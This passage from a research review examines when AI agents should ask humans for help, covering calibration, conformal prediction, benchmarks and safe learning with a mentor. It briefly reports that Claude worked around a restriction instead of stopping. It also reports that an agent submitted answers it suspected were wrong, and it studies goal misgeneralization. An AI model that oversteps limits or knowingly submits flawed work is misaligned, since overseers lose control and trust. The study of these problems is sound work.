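where $s$ is the cost of a search, $\eta$ the cost of the manager's answer, $w$ the cost of one period's delay, and $h$ the chance that the manager is available in a given period. A successful search saves the manager the answer and saves the task an average wait of $1/h$ periods. If $\eta$ and $w$ are both 1, $h$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.1, the agent should give up after five failures.

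When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. At 8, it should ask after three failed searches. At 60, it should ask only after six. That is one more search than it would try while waiting for an answer, because finding the fact before asking avoids the interruption.

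Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an agent with none. The answer can arrive while the agent does that work, whereas a search would take time away from it. In one of their examples, a single search settles whether the fact is in the records, with a 50% chance that it is, and the manager is available half the time. An agent with no other work should search first, and the manager ends up answering in 50% of cases. An agent with one unit of other work should ask at once, which raises the figure to 75%.

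Being able to withdraw a question has a similar effect. In the same example, it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, although the manager answers more often. A company that judged its agents only by how rarely they ask could therefore end up with a worse system.

With several agents, somebody has to decide whose question the manager should answer first. Wang and colleagues show that no score based only on a question's own urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone works in every case. In their counterexample, the manager is always available but answers one question at a time. Task A is urgent, but a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10% chance of settling it. Task C is the least urgent, and only the manager can settle it.

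| Open questions | Total cost if A goes first | Total cost if B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

Adding C reverses the order in which the manager should answer A and B, even though neither task has changed. If the manager answers A first, B and C will probably both have to wait. If the manager answers B first, A's agent can search in the meantime and will probably succeed, which leaves the manager free for C.

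Finding the best plan exactly takes too much computation when there are many tasks. Wang and colleagues' approximation starts with what each task would cost if it had the manager to itself, then adds the extra cost from each pair of tasks sharing the manager. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its plans cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more at worst. They cost 18% to 31% less than plans from three common rules: always asking the most urgent question, asking in random order, and searching once before asking.

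Those rules are easy to beat. The new method saved only 1.1% compared with a method that plans each task properly but ignores the others, though the saving grew to 12% in simulations with 48 tasks. The researchers also ran language-model agents on purchasing tasks, with a script playing the manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was always available, the new method did no better than always asking. When the manager was rarely available, it saved 11% over planning each task alone, but there were only ten trials and the results varied widely.

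The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the chances of success are known. If the system underestimates how often the manager is available, the cost can rise to 10% above the optimum in individual cases. The agents also never act on a guess, so the model leaves out the choice the robot faced with the letters.

### Will anyone answer?

People who aren't paid to help an agent may ignore its questions. Suppose asking a question lowers the agent's score by 3 points whether or not anyone replies, and an answer raises it by 10. If 22% of people reply, asking gains 2.2 points on average, which is less than the 3 it loses, so the agent shouldn't ask. If 33% reply, the average gain is 3.3 points and the agent should ask. An agent can therefore benefit from learning which questions people are willing to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed that robots consider how hard a question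 is to answer, since hard questions produce wrong answers and indecision.

Those two percentages come from a Stanford University field experiment described in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built an agent that asked people about their Instagram photos in the comments. Over eight months, it asked 236,000 questions and used the answers to train a model that answers questions about pictures.

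The agent learned what to ask by reinforcement learning, with a two-part reward. The knowledge reward was higher for questions whose answers the picture model was uncertain about. The interaction reward came from a second model, which learned from every earlier reply or silence to predict whether people would give an informative answer. The researchers compared this agent with three others, two of which used only one of the rewards. The third used both but built its questions word by word, while the main agent chose from a compact range of realistic questions that it had learned beforehand.

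| Agent | Share of questions that got an informative answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | Rose from 22% to 33% | The picture model reached 39.4% accuracy |
| Knowledge reward only | Fell to 12.3% | Accuracy levelled off at 31.4% |
| Interaction reward only | The highest of the four | It kept asking about colours and times of day, and the picture model did not improve |
| Both rewards, built word by word | Fell to 6% | Its questions became incoherent, and the researchers stopped it |

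The agent with only the knowledge reward used a form of active learning, which normally assumes that whoever gets a question will answer it. Its questions grew long and hard, such as whether some tools were made for left-handed or right-handed people. It got about 30,000 answers to 275,000 questions, while the agent with both rewards got 70,000 answers to fewer questions.

The successful agent came to ask more about materials and whether something was in the picture, and less about how many objects there were or why people did things. The wording also matters. According to Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), "What type of animal is that?" may get a sarcastic reply or none, but people are more likely to correct a wrong guess such as "Is that a dog I see?" When the researchers hired people to reword the agent's questions, the response rate was 37%, so the agent's 33% was close to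 what a person could achieve with the same questions.

The model also learned things from the answers that it did not learn from existing datasets. Training on the agent's data raised accuracy from 18% to 39%, while training on the same number of labels from standard datasets raised it from 11% to 17%. The test favoured the agent's data because both used pictures from social media, but those are also the pictures the agent has to handle.

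The agent needed a lot of human support. Paid workers checked every question for offensive content before it went out, and the researchers wrote to each user afterwards to explain the study. The agent collected answers and retrained from time to time instead of learning from each answer as it arrived, so it combined choosing its own questions with something close to scheduled retraining.

The agent's reward accounted for the failure to get data when a question was ignored, but not for any annoyance to the person who received it. About 166,000 of its questions got no informative answer. Whether the experiment was worthwhile under the formula depends on how much those questions bothered people, which the researchers did not measure.

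## Can an agent tell when it needs help?

The formula for the value of asking is reliable only when the agent is calibrated. For example, when a calibrated agent is 90% sure, it is right about 90% of the time.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a small language model that can pass its task to a stronger one. The small model repeatedly estimates its own chance of success and hands over the task when that seems worthwhile. The paper proves that the method's success depends on how well calibrated these estimates are, and in its simulations the method failed when calibration was poor. It leaves open whether current language models produce accurate enough signals.

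An agent can't check its confidence against the right answer, because if it had the answer it wouldn't need to ask. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signals.

### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing models

The greeting robot asks for a name when a face is far from every face it knows. Liu and colleagues define the novelty of an input $x'$ as its distance from the nearest known category:

$$\mu(x') = \min\{\mu_1(x'), \dots, \mu_k(x')\}$$

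Here $\mu_i(x')$ is the distance from category $i$, and $k$ is the number of categories. If the result reaches a threshold $\gamma$, the robot treats the input as new. Suppose it measures distance in standard deviations, and David's face is 6 away from John's and 4 away from that of the closest guest. His novelty score is 4, so with a threshold of 3 the robot asks his name. John's twin brother might score only 1, and the robot would greet him as John. A lower threshold would help the robot recognize more strangers as new, but it might then treat John as a stranger after he grows a beard.

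An input's distance from familiar examples is also a poor guide to whether the agent needs to ask about it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far from everybody else's at the company but isn't unknown. The opposite case, in which a familiar input needs a new response, is more troublesome. If the hotel's guests start to prefer being greeted by surname, their faces look the same as before but the right greeting has changed. Liu and colleagues leave this kind of drift out of their framework.

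A second signal is disagreement. Engineers can give the same question to several models, or to one model several times with small variations, and have the agent ask a person when the answers differ. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Robots That Ask For Help* with a language model that chose a robot's next step. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted how often it picked each option.

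The method worked well when the allowed error rate was fairly high. But in some scenarios none of the 20 versions picked the right option, so the method gave that option a probability of zero, and beyond some point more human help brought no improvement. All 20 versions came from the same model, so a misconception in its weights could affect every one of them. Each decision also took 20 times as much computation.

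### A list of options with a guarantee

Ren and colleagues' method, KnowNo, lets the user choose how often the robot may fail. In their example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls on it, one plastic and one metal.

The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the researchers first test the model on $N = 400$ example scenarios in which a person has marked the right option. For each scenario $i$ they compute

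$$\kappa_i = 1 - p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high $\kappa_i$ means the model did badly. They sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate the user will accept. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, that is the 341st score. Call it $\hat q$ and suppose it is 0.8. In every new scenario, the robot keeps all the options with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q = 0.2$.

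If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both stay on the list, and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

This method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of being among the lowest 341, in which case the robot's list includes the right option. That figure is an average over all the sets of examples the researchers might have collected. In practice, they choose a slightly stricter threshold so that the 85% guarantee holds with 99% probability for the set they actually have.

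The proof does not require a good model, but a poor one makes the robot ask for help more often. The researchers replaced Google's PaLM-2L with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. The robot still met its target success rate of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

A task with several steps needs a different calibration because each action affects what the robot faces next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo scores each example task by the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step, then applies one threshold throughout. In a test with a real robot arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, the target was to complete 75% of tasks. The robot completed 74%, compared with 38% when it had no help. KnowNo needed help at 58% of steps, while a version that used the same probabilities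 without the calibration needed it at 72% to do about as well. The robot still asked for help often, at least once in 92% of its runs.

Several of the method's assumptions are hard to meet in deployment. The most important is that new scenarios come from the same source as the examples. If a robot is calibrated in one kitchen, the method's guarantee doesn't carry over to the next, and an agent that learns on the job is mainly meant to handle situations nobody prepared for. Labelling 400 examples took between 1.5 and 4 hours, so an owner could repeat the process at home, as Ren and colleagues suggest, but that is a lot of help to ask for.

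The guarantee is also an average, so a robot that is right 85% of the time could be wrong every time about some rare and dangerous object. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, and it covers only which step the robot chooses, not whether the robot carries it out. In an office kitchen, the robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

A much simpler approach is to have the model state whether it is "certain" or "uncertain". In Ren and colleagues' simulations, this did well at some success rates, but the user cannot set the rate.

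### Learning to recognise being stuck

All these signals come from the input or from the model's choice among possible answers, but an agent can also learn from experience to recognize trouble. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to simulated robots that learn by trial and error. If such a robot knocks a mug off the table, it can't continue until somebody puts the mug back. The researchers call these situations irreversible, meaning that the robot can't reverse them itself, although a person can.

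The PAINT system trains a second neural network to estimate the chance that the robot can still recover without help. When the estimate falls below 50%, the robot asks for a reset. PAINT also uses these estimates to lower the robot's reward when it gets stuck, so the robot learns to avoid such situations as well as to report them.

The network needs examples that a person has labelled "stuck" or "not stuck". Earlier methods needed a label for every step. With PAINT, the person only has to find the step where the mug fell, because a mug on the floor stays there. The person looks at the middle of the recording. If the mug is still on the table, it must have fallen later, so the person looks at the middle of the second half, and so on. A recording of 100,000 steps takes about 17 looks. In one test, a maze with trenches, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels instead of 200,000.

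On two tasks with a robot arm, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one for every 25,000 steps, and its requests for resets became rarer as training went on. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. PAINT needed about 750 resets on a harder task with a simulated running animal that could flip onto its back.

The network can recognise only the kinds of trouble the robot has already been in. If a new kind turns up late in training, the network may classify it as harmless, and the robot may then continue for a long time without asking for help. In the maze, the network made the opposite mistake. It classified the agent as stuck everywhere off the route to the goal, including in places the agent could easily leave. This did no harm because the agent had no reason to go to those places, but a household robot with many tasks would have reason to go almost anywhere. Xie and colleagues tested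 the system only in simulation.

Even when the network is right, the request comes after the mug has fallen. That is acceptable if somebody can pick the mug up.

### Sure of the wrong goal

A confident agent may also be pursuing something its developers never intended. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help can prevent the resulting failures. It used CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, but in the test it could be anywhere. An agent trained this way tends to jump over the coin and run on to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but no longer does.

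The mentor was another program that had been trained on levels with moved coins, and it chose the action whenever the agent asked for help. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods when they asked for help equally often.

Five of the signals measured how sure the agent was of its next action. For example, it might ask for help when its confidence fell below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. All five improved the results, even when the agent rarely asked. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin.

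The timing makes sense because these signals measure doubt about the next action, given the goal the agent has learned. An agent that has learned to reach the right-hand wall has no such doubt when it meets a coin, because it treats the coin as something to jump over. It becomes unsure only at the wall, when the level doesn't end as it always did before. A household robot that had learned to clear every table, instead of putting away what its owner has finished with, would likewise have no doubt about clearing away the letters.

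The researchers then tried a distance signal, which scored how much each moment differed from the training levels. It worked better when based on the agent's internal representation of the game (the numbers inside its neural network) than on the picture on the screen, where the coin takes up very few pixels. Asking at random moments did about as well as the distance signal and clearly better than all five confidence signals. Random questions are spread over the whole level, so the mentor probably gets more chances to steer the agent before it passes the coin.

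To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor, an advantage a deployed agent couldn't have. The helper given the screen as input called the mentor at 11.4% of the moments when the coin was there, and never when it wasn't. The helper given only the agent's internal representation called less often when the coin was there (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to call near ledges, where coins often lay. Both helpers did far better than the other methods.

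The likely explanation is that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. In training, running right was always enough, so keeping track of the coin would have earned no extra reward. If so, no signal computed from that network can reveal that the coin has moved. KnowNo's calibration might catch the problem if the examples included levels with moved coins, but somebody would have to know beforehand that the coins would move.

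### Noticing what a task leaves out

The CoinRun agent was a small network that had played only one game. Current language models represent far more about their situation, so a more useful test is whether they notice that something is missing from a task and ask about it.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues built *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* at Scale AI to test whether agents can tell when they need help, and released it in April 2026. It has 300 tasks, half of them programming and half database queries. In each task, trained annotators removed, contradicted or made vague three to five details, for a total of 1,131. One task asks for the number of "quick" pit stops in motor races without defining "quick". Another asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. The annotators had to avoid details that an experienced engineer could guess, and they kept a task only if models without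 access to a person solved it no more than 5% of the time.

Agents usually can't spot these gaps from the instructions alone. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could only read the task description and ask questions.

A language model plays the person. It compares the agent's question with a list of the gaps and returns the missing detail if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The benchmark then scores the agent's questions:

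$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{all gaps}}$$

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, while the Ask-F1 score is 14.5%.

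The early results were poor. With all the details supplied, the four models in the main test solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The database tasks show how differently they went about it:

| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Questions per task | Gaps it asked about | Relevant questions |
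|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 1.0 | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 6.6 | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 4.5 | 61% | 54% |

Results were worse on the programming tasks, where no model in this group solved more than 10%. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common programming practice that they fill the gaps with plausible guesses.

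Part of this collapse follows from the design of the test. An agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task, so it can ask most of the right questions and still fail most of the tasks. If it finds each of four gaps with a probability of 0.6, it finds all four only 13% of the time, and does so at least once in three independent attempts about 34% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which found 61% of the gaps, came close to that result.

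The researchers also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly built on a wrong belief without noticing that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that something was wrong and submitted its answer anyway. *HiL-Bench*, a summary for Scale's blog (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that it did this in 45% of 20 database failures when it had no way to ask for help, and in 40% (8 of 20) when it could ask. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an agent that detects a problem doesn't always ask about it.

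Newer models do much better. These are some of the scores on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard as it stood on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 ± 4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 ± 4.38 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 ± 4.48 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65.32 ± 5.19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00 ± 5.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 ± 5.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 ± 5.62 |
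| GPT 5.4 | 9.67 ± 3.87 |

The score column has no label, but it appears to show the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts. GPT 5.4's score of 9.67 is close to the 9% of tasks it solved in the original paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% in the paper and scores 38.33 here, so these scores can be compared only with one another, not with the paper's results. The page's commentary still lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model because it was written before the scores were posted.

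Guessing almost never works on these tasks, so the leading models must now be finding every gap in most of them at least once in three attempts. A deployed agent usually gets only one attempt. A score of 80% over three attempts implies only that the average success rate per attempt is between about 41% and 80%. The rate is about 41% if every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, and 80% if the model always solves the same tasks. The score also doesn't show how many useless questions the agent asked.

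The conditions also favour the agent. The instructions tell it that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. The simulated person is never busy or annoyed. Scale has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers could have trained on them.

Training can improve an agent's questions directly. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 120 tasks of one type. Each relevant question earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end, the model also earned a bonus equal to the fraction of the task's gaps it had asked about. In a task with four gaps, finding one is worth 0.55 points, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. A higher penalty would encourage the agent to ask fewer questions.

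Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and that the model solved more tasks too. Training on one type of task also improved its questions on the other, though by less, so the model probably had not just memorised which details tend to be missing from databases. But each test used only 30 new tasks, and the same simulated person judged the questions in training and testing, so the model may partly have learned which wordings that judge accepts.

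### Asking at the right moment

HiL-Bench scores which questions an agent asks, but not how early it asks them. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing in more than 6,000 runs on long tasks. They supplied a correct clarification about the goal, the input, a constraint or the context at a chosen point, instead of waiting for the agents to ask. When any of these arrived after the middle of the task, the agents did worse than without it.

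That is a stronger result than in CoinRun, where late help was still better than none, possibly because the mentor took over the controls. An agent that receives only a fact has to fix its own work, and it may end up with a mixture of two plans.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines everyday use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

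Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for both kinds of stop. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
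| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of Claude's stops show that it noticed a gap in its knowledge. Claude can ask for approval or a password without judging its own uncertainty. In nearly a third of the interruptions, people supplied context or corrections, and Claude probably should have asked in at least some of those cases.

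Anthropic takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, that some questions may be unnecessary, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. Unlike HiL-Bench, these sessions have no list of the gaps, so nobody knows how many questions Claude should have asked. Complex tasks also contain more decisions to ask about, so an agent that asks at the wrong times could show the same increase.

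Besides answering Claude's questions, users interrupted it on their own initiative. Those with around 10 sessions of experience did so in 5% of turns. Experienced users did so in about 9%, even though they more often let it act without step-by-step approval. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

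Models may also guess when they lack a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge across more than 40 topics and allows models to decline to answer. At launch, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a version without the questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on that version.

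In that test, the model gets a complete question and only has to judge whether it knows the answer. On HiL-Bench, it must first notice that information is missing. A model could therefore be good at declining questions about facts it doesn't know and still overlook that a customer forgot to define "quick".

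## Can asking protect a learner from permanent mistakes?

The robot that knocked a mug off the table could ask for help afterwards because a person could put the mug back. But if a program that reads X-rays sends home a patient with cancer, the harm may be permanent. To avoid mistakes like that, the agent has to ask before it acts, and a small body of theory covers when asking first is enough.

### Why trial and error needs recoverable mistakes

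A trial-and-error learner tries the possible actions and repeats those that turn out well. Theorists usually judge it by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a reference such as the best fixed policy. They count the learner as successful if its average regret per step falls towards zero as the run gets longer. It can do very badly at first and still meet this standard, because good results later make up for it.

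*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all of this theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Some models let the learner start over after each attempt. Others assume it can always get from any situation to any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) notes that most methods with proven guarantees either rule out fatal mistakes or accept many of them during training.

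Without such an assumption, a learner on its own can't succeed reliably. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can only find out which is which by trying one, after which it can't switch. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

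A low average risk doesn't solve the problem either, because the risks accumulate. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

To have a 99% chance over the same run, it would need a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 per step.

Even if a learner's average risk per step shrinks as the run gets longer, its chance of making a fatal mistake can still grow. A learner whose average risk over $T$ steps is $1/\sqrt{T}$ succeeds by the usual standard, because the average goes to zero as $T$ grows. Over a million steps, that average is only 0.1%, but taking such a risk a million times makes a fatal mistake practically certain.

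Averages can also mislead an agent that plans ahead. If a push either barely moves a glass or sends it off the table, the average of the two end positions may still be on the table. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only the average outcome of each action cannot avoid irreversible outcomes.

### Learning from a mentor instead of from mistakes

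Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace trial and error with questions to a mentor. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. In the X-ray example, the mentor is a doctor, the input could be the size of a spot on a patient's lung, and the actions could be ordering a biopsy or sending the patient home. Since a biopsy can also do harm, the agent can't stay safe by always ordering one.

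Each action has a payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, including a single serious medical error. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it can learn only from the mentor.

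The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret compares this product with the one it would have had by following the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ throughout:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

With a good algorithm, the expected value of this total regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help must both go to zero as $T$ grows. An agent that always asks meets the regret requirement but never learns to work alone.

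To avoid asking about everything, the agent has to apply the mentor's answer about one input to others like it. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works for similar inputs and call the assumption local generalization:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The left side is the difference in safety, on input $x$, between the mentor's action for $x$ and the mentor's action for another input $x'$. The right side is the distance between the two inputs multiplied by a constant $L$. Suppose $L$ is 0.02 per millimetre and the doctor has shown the program what to do about a 3 mm spot. Doing the same for a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

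### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with local generalization, asking does not always work. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's rate of asking goes to zero, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1. This means that on some problems where the mentor would be perfectly safe, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking at a constant rate.

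The proof constructs such a problem by dividing the range of possible inputs into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, while the other is safe at the edges and becomes riskier towards the middle, as fast as $L$ allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, which action is safe throughout can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one.

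Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $L = 1$. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through the run is about $e^{-11.25}$, or roughly 1 in 77,000.

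The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. With a million sections, each wrong guess would be so low-risk that an agent guessing wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of survival.

### When the agent can stop asking so often

A real doctor's decisions don't switch unpredictably 10,000 times as a spot gets larger. Plaut and colleagues prove that both requirements can be met if the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough set of policies and the agent knows this set in advance.

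They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the set of policies contains one for every possible combination of answers. For example, the set of rules that order a biopsy for every spot above some size has a VC dimension of 1. For a single spot, such a rule can give either answer, but for two spots of different sizes, no rule in the set orders a biopsy for the smaller one only. In the problem with 10,000 sections, every combination of answers is possible, so the VC dimension is 10,000.

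The VC dimension must be finite, and the inputs must be somewhat random. Without that randomness, an opponent could keep choosing sizes where the program is still unsure of the cutoff and make it wrong again and again. If an opponent can choose the inputs freely, the set of rules must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even these cutoff rules don't meet. These are the same conditions under which a learner can succeed when no mistake is fatal. Asking for help and local generalization extend that success to problems with fatal mistakes.

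The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random at each step, favouring those with higher weights. It then asks the mentor in two situations:

- **At random, with a fixed probability.** After each of these questions, it lowers the weights of the policies that would have given a different answer.
- **When the proposed action has no close precedent.** The agent looks for the nearest input for which the mentor demonstrated that same action, and asks if it is too far away.

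The check for a precedent is stricter than the greeting robot's test for an unfamiliar face because it also considers the proposed action. If a 5 mm spot is very similar to several that the doctor has assessed, but the doctor ordered a biopsy for all of them, the program has no close precedent for sending the patient home and must ask before doing so.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose the run has a million steps, the only input is a size scaled between 0 and 1, and $L$ is again 1. The algorithm then asks at random 10% of the time and requires a precedent within 0.0001. If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 1%. The ignored factors are large enough that the theorem does not guarantee 1% for a run of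 this length.

The total regret shrinks as the *planned* length of the run grows, because the algorithm uses that length to set how close a precedent must be. An agent with a longer planned run therefore has to be more careful from the first day.

### Actions that change what happens next

The 2024 paper deals only with avoiding catastrophe, but people also want an agent to do useful work. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that earn rewards and never get to start again, in environments where each action affects the next situation and some changes are permanent.

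This requires a different comparison. The original regret scores the mentor on the inputs that the agent meets. For rewards, that would be too lenient. If the agent drove a car into a lake, its later performance would be compared with that of a mentor in the same lake, who couldn't do well either. The 2025 paper therefore lets the mentor start from the same place and follow their own path:

$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{mentor}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{agent}}]$$

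Here $G$ is the total reward over a run of $T$ steps, each of which earns between 0 and 1.

Under similar conditions, both this regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements that describe a situation. The average regret per step is therefore guaranteed to go to zero, whereas the 2024 paper guarantees this for the total regret. The total can grow here because a single mistake may lower the reward at every later step. An agent with a small chance $R$ of making such a mistake can lose about $T \times R$ points over the run.

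A low average regret is more reassuring here than in the earlier $1/\sqrt{T}$ example, because this regret includes the lasting effects of each mistake. An agent that entered "Hell" at the first step would lose almost every point, so a low average means early disasters are unlikely. A disaster in the last 1% of the run, however, would add at most 0.01 to the average regret. For late disasters, the paper separately shows that the same algorithm's total regret for avoiding catastrophe still goes to zero.

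Earlier guarantees of this kind, including Kosoy's, required a finite number of possible situations, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. The 2025 result allows infinitely many, which is more realistic because an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each of many possible worlds and updates these probabilities as it learns. The agent considers the most probable worlds, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. For each plan, it calculates the expected reward in whichever of these worlds is worst for that plan, then picks the plan for which this reward is highest.

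To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one possible world and one possible mentor policy at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor to choose the action if the result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. They also prove that an agent that is pessimistic enough is unlikely to be the first to cause any given event, even one its designers never thought to forbid.

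Suppose the event is a house fire, and none has happened yet. Imagine a second world identical to the real one except that after the first fire all rewards are zero forever. Until there is a fire, the agent's observations are the same in both worlds, so it can't rule out the second. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second world is always among those the agent considers, and any plan that starts a fire has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

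The probability that the agent causes the first fire is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent gives to the real world at the start, and $c_E$ is how probable the second world is compared with the real one. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.5 and $c_E$ is 0.001, getting this limit down to 5% requires a $\beta$ of 0.999975. At 0.95 the formula gives 100, which guarantees nothing.

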